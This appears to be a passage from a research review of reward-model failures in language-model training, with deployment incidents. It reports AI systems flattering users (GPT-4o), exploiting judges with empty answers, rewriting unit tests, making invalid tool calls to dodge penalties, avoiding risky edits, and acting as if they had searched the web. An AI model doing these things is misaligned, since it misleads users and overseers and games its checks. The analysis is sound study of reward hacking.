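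Length is harder to separate from quality, because a longer answer is sometimes better. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) tested two ways of weakening the link between length and score. Both lowered overall accuracy and more than doubled the failure rate on prompts where people preferred the longer answer. Removing the preference for length entirely would therefore replace errors that favor longer answers with errors that favor shorter ones.

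Scoring answers against a written checklist doesn't avoid the problem. *Reward Bias Substitution* cites a case in which 90.2% of a checklist's weight was on things an answer should include and the rest on things it should avoid. Longer answers met more of the inclusion criteria, and the policy's answers grew longer.

Comparing two versions of an answer that differ in only one respect isolates such a preference better. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025) did this with questions that people had put to chatbots, and compared reward models' choices with people's. The reward models favoured vague answers and jargon more often than people did, with a gap of over 50%. For structured answers, such as lists, the gap was only about 15%, so people shared much of the reward models' preference for structure.

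Reward models also tend to favour answers that agree with the user. *One Bias After Another* (2026) found this in all five reward models it tested, though four newer ones did much better than an older one. Some biases are easy to correct by removing one direction from the network's internal representation, but the bias towards agreement is not, because its direction also carries information about quality, and users are often right.

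### Answers with no content

Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge*, found a more extreme failure by accident while training a policy with a language model as judge. The judge was given a question, a reference answer and the policy's answer, and output yes or no. The policy collapsed to answers of fewer than 30 tokens, often just an opening such as "Solution" or "Thought process:", and the judge kept marking them correct.

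They then tested ten such responses, including a blank space and a colon, on many judges from 2024 and 2025. None of the responses contains an answer, so every "yes" from a judge is a mistake.

| Judge | Average share marked correct | Highest share | Agreement with people on ordinary answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-72B | 66.8% | 90.9% | 0.88 |
| LLaMA3-70B | 80.6% | 95.1% | 0.81 |
| GPT-4o | 14.6% | 53.6% | 0.90 |

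The last column is Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement. Qwen2.5-72B's judgments of ordinary answers closely matched people's, but it marked a single colon as correct on 91% of grade-school maths problems. This error is too consistent to be random noise, and tests on ordinary answers barely reveal it.

More capable judges were not reliably safer. Among Qwen models, those with 7 to 14 billion parameters had high agreement and relatively few such mistakes, but the mistakes became more common again at 32 and 72 billion. Having the judge reason first and taking a majority vote of five verdicts raised the 7-billion-parameter model's average mistake rate from 12.6% to 40.4%. Hiding the question worked much better, cutting the 72-billion-parameter model's average rate on grade-school maths from 87.6% to zero. One possible explanation is that a strong judge solves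 the problem itself and then compares its own solution, instead of the policy's, with the reference.

Zhao and colleagues also fixed the weakness by adding 20,000 opening sentences, labelled as wrong answers, to 160,000 ordinary training examples. The resulting 7-billion-parameter judge accepted only 0.1% of the empty responses, none of which had appeared in its training data, and its agreement with people was 0.90. The fix generalised to new examples of the same trick. It may not generalise to different tricks, since Baldo and colleagues found that a policy could still exploit a reward model after they had retrained it on known exploits.

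### Why optimised changes are a harder test

Optimisation selects changes according to the reward model's score, whereas translation and random typos change the text without regard to it. Suppose an answer has 2,000 small features, such as choices between synonyms, and each one raises or lowers the score by 0.02 for no good reason. Setting them all at random typically moves the score by about 0.9, because most of the effects cancel, while setting each one to raise the score adds 40.

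The score of a reward model with 20 such features, each worth 0.2, would also move by about 0.9 under random changes, but optimisation could raise it by only 4. A test with random changes can't distinguish between the two reward models. Wu and colleagues designed their changes by hand, without reference to any particular reward model, and expect changes learned from a model's scores to do more damage.

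Accuracy also stays the same when a change raises both scores equally. If adding a list gives every answer 2 extra points, adding lists to both answers in a test won't affect accuracy. But a policy can write answers with or without a list, so it will learn to include one every time. Wu and colleagues found that some of their changes hardly affected accuracy but shifted the scores drastically. This is one reason accuracy can be a poor guide to how useful a reward model is in training.

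Hand-made tests can also exaggerate the danger. A policy that starts from ordinary English is unlikely to discover look-alike letters from another alphabet, especially under a KL penalty, so the near-random scores on such text may never matter. It could much more easily discover flattering code comments and extra length. A failure should therefore count for more if a policy could plausibly find it, and the empty answers should count for a great deal because a policy actually found them.

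### Whether detecting unfamiliar inputs helps

Developers could distrust a score whenever the input looks unlike the training data. LeVine and colleagues tried this with a formula that needs only the scores of the two answers, a and b:

S = −log(e^(r(a)) + e^(r(b))).

A high S is treated as a sign of an unfamiliar input. When a familiar pair was compared with a translated one, the translated pair had the higher S 77% of the time if both the source text and the summaries were in another language, and 63% of the time if only the source text was. Guessing would give 50%. A threshold that classified 95% of one group correctly would misclassify 60–72% of the other.

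This method is especially unsuitable for catching overoptimisation. If both answers score 0, S is −0.7. If one of them scores 10 instead, S is about −10, which the method treats as very familiar. An answer that exploits the reward model has an unusually high score, so the method would rate it as more familiar than an honest answer. S also depends on the zero point of the scores, which the training comparisons don't determine.

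Other detectors avoid these faults by measuring how far an input's internal representation is from those of the training data, or how much several reward models' scores differ. But reward models can score unfamiliar inputs correctly, and a detector that rejected every Spanish answer would discard scores that are mostly right. Reward models can also wrongly score inputs that look familiar. Many ordinary answers start with the word "Solution", and an answer that is 30% too long may look normal.

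Detection is therefore most useful for inputs far from the training data, where the reward model that LeVine and colleagues tested was already less confident. For errors on inputs closer to the training data, *From Approximation to Emergence* recommends checking the reward model's calibration during training and reading the outputs with the most extreme scores. Reading those outputs would have exposed the one-word answers quickly, but it works only if the reader can recognise a bad answer.

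## Evidence from deployed systems

When developers train a chatbot for release, they usually optimise several rewards at once and have no measure of its true quality. But they can see how large numbers of people react to it, and some have published accounts of faults they traced to a reward. In the best-known case, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT, in April 2025 because the updated model flattered users.

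### The GPT-4o update

OpenAI finished releasing the update on 25 April. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the new version flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

OpenAI trains ChatGPT on a weighted mix of reward signals for things such as correctness, safety and whether users like the answers. One update added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons, along with changes to memory and fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting flattery.

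Changes that are harmless individually can be harmful together, as a made-up example shows. Suppose the total reward for a flattering answer is 1 point lower than for a frank one, and each of three changes raises the flattering answer's reward by 0.4. The flattering answer is 0.2 behind after two changes and 0.2 ahead after three. If the two answers are equally likely at first and β = 0.1, the best policy gives the flattering answer 0.2% of the time after one change, 12% after two and 88% after three.

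OpenAI's offline tests of the combined model generally looked good, though none of the tests required before a launch tracked flattery. A small share of users received the new version in an A/B test and seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, but they were more concerned about its tone and style, and nobody explicitly flagged flattery. OpenAI launched the update because of the users' reactions and later called this the wrong decision.

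The A/B test was a weak check because it relied on the same kind of evidence as the new reward. OpenAI judges such tests by thumbs ratings, side-by-side preferences and usage, and a model trained to earn thumbs-ups should do well on these measures whether or not its answers are good for people. Ensembles have a similar limitation, since they can't detect an error that all their members share. The expert testers' impressions were a different kind of evidence.

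After the release, OpenAI's staff spent the weekend monitoring early usage, user feedback and internal signals, and by Sunday they could see that the model was not behaving as intended. They changed its system prompt that night and on Monday began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

The new signal seems to have given too much weight to something that users value. A thumbs-down usually means that something went wrong, and most people like a supportive reply. In its first account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI blamed too much focus on short-term feedback for answers that were "overly supportive but disingenuous". The good offline results also suggest that the model remained competent at most tasks, which would be surprising if its reward had become unrelated to quality.

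But moderate overweighting can still do serious harm. Suppose extra agreement benefits 95% of users by 0.1 points each and harms the other 5%, who are about to do something rash, by 3 points each. The average effect is negative, even though nearly everyone benefits a little. Raters' predictable errors would produce this pattern because they consistently favour agreement, which independent noise would not do.

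The evidence about the cause is incomplete. OpenAI described its explanation as an early assessment and did not report retraining the model without the thumbs signal. Restoring the old version removed every change at once, so it couldn't show which one was responsible.

### Hearts and goodbyes at Meta

In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) at Meta trained a reward model to predict whether a user of the Meta AI chatbot would mark a reply with a heart. Users do this for only about 0.1% of replies. The researchers chose hearts partly because they correlate with continued use. New users whose share of replies marked with hearts was 10 percentage points higher had 8% higher odds of still being active in the second week.

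At first, the reward model predicted users' reactions very well. Across ten versions of the chatbot that had not been directly optimised for hearts, its average score on 10,000 fixed prompts had a correlation of 0.95 with the change in how often real users gave hearts.

They then trained two versions with the heart reward added to rewards for helpfulness and safety, and compared them with a baseline in a live test. Each version received at least a million prompts.

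| Weight on hearts | Change in heart rate (95% interval) | Replies containing "bye" | Change in helpfulness score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 0.72% | – |
| 0.1 | +9.7% (0.7% to 18.7%) | 2.0% | −4% |
| 0.3 | +28% (18.7% to 37.4%) | 2.8% | −16% |

At the higher weight, the chatbot sometimes said goodbye in every reply to a user who was typing gibberish. Both trained versions also asked about half as many follow-up questions as the baseline. Han and colleagues traced the goodbyes to the training data, where replies containing "bye" were twice as likely as average to get a heart, because people tend to leave hearts at the end of a conversation. This is an example of causal Goodhart, because a pleasant conversation leads to both a goodbye and a heart, but an early goodbye doesn't make the conversation pleasant.

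The increase in goodbyes explains little of the rise in hearts. If replies with "bye" still earned twice the usual number of hearts, raising their share from 0.72% to 2.8% would increase the heart rate by only about 2%. The most visible change was a more cheerful tone. Replies stayed about the same length.

The reward model predicted hearts quite well, even for policies trained against it. The larger problem was that earning hearts is not the same as being useful. The reward model also penalised justified refusals, since people rarely give hearts to a chatbot that refuses their requests. Filtering the training data barely helped, so the researchers relied on the safety reward to compensate.

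Most of this fits a reward model that moderately overweights warmth. The repeated goodbyes look more like a small case of the separate-function picture, because the reward model applied a pattern from ordinary conversations in a setting where it no longer made sense. Han and colleagues didn't report whether those goodbyes earned any hearts. The fall in helpfulness is also uncertain, because another reward model, not people, judged the new replies.

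### A reward for goblins

OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes a stranger case with a better-documented cause. After the launch of GPT-5.1, the use of "goblin" in ChatGPT's answers rose by 175%. A later investigation found that the optional "Nerdy" personality produced 2.5% of all answers but 66.7% of goblin mentions, so its answers mentioned goblins at about 78 times the rate of other answers.

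The investigators compared training outputs that contained "goblin" or "gremlin" with outputs for the same task that didn't. The reward meant to encourage the Nerdy personality tended to score the outputs with these words higher in 76.2% of the data sets they checked. OpenAI doesn't explain how it calculated this reward, but playfulness would be hard to score without some kind of learned model.

The score was somewhat related to what OpenAI wanted, since a metaphor about a goblin can be playful. Much of the trouble came from repetition. A reward that scores one answer at a time gives the hundredth goblin metaphor as much credit as the first, although users who have seen the other 99 will be tired of them. Training on such a reward could produce an annoying chatbot even if the reward scores each individual answer correctly.

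The habit also spread beyond the Nerdy personality. OpenAI applied the reward only when that personality was on, but during training, mentions rose by nearly the same proportion when it was off. This shows that the policy generalised too broadly, but not how the reward would have scored those other answers, because OpenAI never used it on them. Developers had also reused some of the model's outputs as training examples, which probably reinforced the habit. GPT-5.5 had the habit too because its training began before anyone found the cause, even though OpenAI never released that model with the Nerdy personality.

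### Correcting the reward or stopping early

Other developers have reported dealing with reward faults during training. *MiniMax-M1* (2025), a report on a model from the Chinese company MiniMax, describes an AI judge that favoured longer answers regardless of the quality of their reasoning. The developers tried training the judge on answers of more varied length, adding examples designed to fool it and changing its architecture. These measures often failed to stop the policy from exploiting length. The developers therefore monitored length throughout training and recalibrated the judge whenever answers grew longer without getting better.

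For open-ended tasks, this judge scored each answer −1, 0 or 1 by comparing it with a reference answer. Scores in this range can't have a heavy tail, so rare, enormous errors can't explain the exploitation on these tasks. Length was sometimes a useful sign of quality. As the model's answers to competition maths problems grew to an average of more than 20,000 tokens, its accuracy on one set rose from 68% to 80%. The judge seems to have given length too much weight.

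DeepSeek limited its use of a learned reward. In *DeepSeek-R1* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2025), the final stage of reinforcement learning lasted 1,700 steps, but the developers used preference-based rewards only in the last 400 because they had found that more steps with such rewards could lead to reward hacking.

The KL penalty probably provided little protection. The developers kept most of their settings from an earlier stage, in which β was 0.001. At that value, a score difference of 0.01 changes the best policy as much as a difference of 1 does when β = 0.1. In that earlier stage, they also replaced the reference model with the latest policy every 400 steps. Early stopping therefore probably constrained the policy more than the penalty did.

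The final stage still improved the model considerably, raising its score on Arena-Hard, a benchmark of chatbot answers judged by GPT-4, from 75.6 to 92.3. Some of this gain may reflect preferences that GPT-4 shares with the language model that labeled the reward model's training data, because Guo and colleagues used Arena-Hard's prompt format for the labeling.

### Cheating on fixed checks

Before those last 400 steps, DeepSeek's final stage relied on rules, such as checking whether a maths answer is correct. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) discusses learned rewards and fixed checks together, since a policy can exploit either. But the exploitation of a fixed check is little evidence of how a learned reward generalises. A unit test, for example, runs a program on chosen inputs and compares the outputs with the expected ones. A coding agent that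 writes a program that merely stores the expected outputs, or that rewrites the test, exploits a flaw in a check that people designed. This isn't a failure to generalise, because the test has no training distribution.

Rewards based on users' behaviour can have similar gaps. *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, describes two in a coding model at the software company Cursor. The team had discarded any example with an invalid tool call, such as a malformed request to read a file, so the model learned to make invalid calls on tasks it was likely to fail to avoid a negative reward. It also learned to ask clarifying questions instead of making risky edits, since the reward didn't penalise it for code it hadn't written. The team fixed the first problem by counting invalid calls as failures and the second by changing the reward function.

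Jackson and colleagues argue that real users make cheating easier to catch than simulated tasks do. They add that if a reward captures what users want, raising it must produce a better model. That condition is hard to meet. When OpenAI and Meta used reactions from real users, their trained models learned to please people in ways the developers didn't want.

Some incidents have no documented cause of either kind. GPT-5.1 sometimes used its web browser as a calculator while behaving as if it had searched. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, call this reward hacking but don't identify the reward responsible, so the incident can't help decide between the two pictures.

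### Limits of the record

None of these developers measured the intended objective, V. OpenAI's published guidelines discourage flattery but don't provide a score for each answer. We therefore can't tell how far V fell or whether it fell below its starting value, both of which the controlled experiments could measure. We also can't calculate how the error X varies with V.

The record of incidents leaves out faults that nobody noticed. Overuse of the word "goblin" is easy to count, but a slight increase in unjustified confidence would be harder to detect because there is no distinctive word to search for. Reward models that worked well are also missing, because developers rarely investigate a product that behaves as intended. The record therefore can't show how often reward models fail.

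Systematic audits can find some of the missing faults. Williams and colleagues, who work at OpenAI, had new models answer messages from earlier conversations and searched the replies for misbehaviour. They found that this method would have revealed the calculator habit before GPT-5.1 was released. But they forecast 1.7 cases of the habit per 100,000 replies for GPT-5.4, and the actual rate was 35.2.

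Rare faults are even harder to detect. Williams and colleagues calculated that an audit of about 700,000 real replies could reliably rule out a new fault only if it would occur in at least 3 of every 100,000 replies, assuming ten occurrences are enough to detect a fault. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users in April 2025. Even if each had received only one reply a week, a fault in 1 of every 100,000 replies, too rare for such an audit to reliably rule out, would have occurred 5,000 times a week.

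Developers also intervene before a flawed reward has its full effect. OpenAI withdrew its update within days, MiniMax recalibrated its judge and DeepSeek used its learned reward for only 400 steps. The faults they reported mostly look like moderate overweighting, but this is only weak evidence that errors far from the training data behave like noise. Developers could have reported the same faults with a reward model that scored gibberish highest, if training had always stopped before the policy began to write gibberish.
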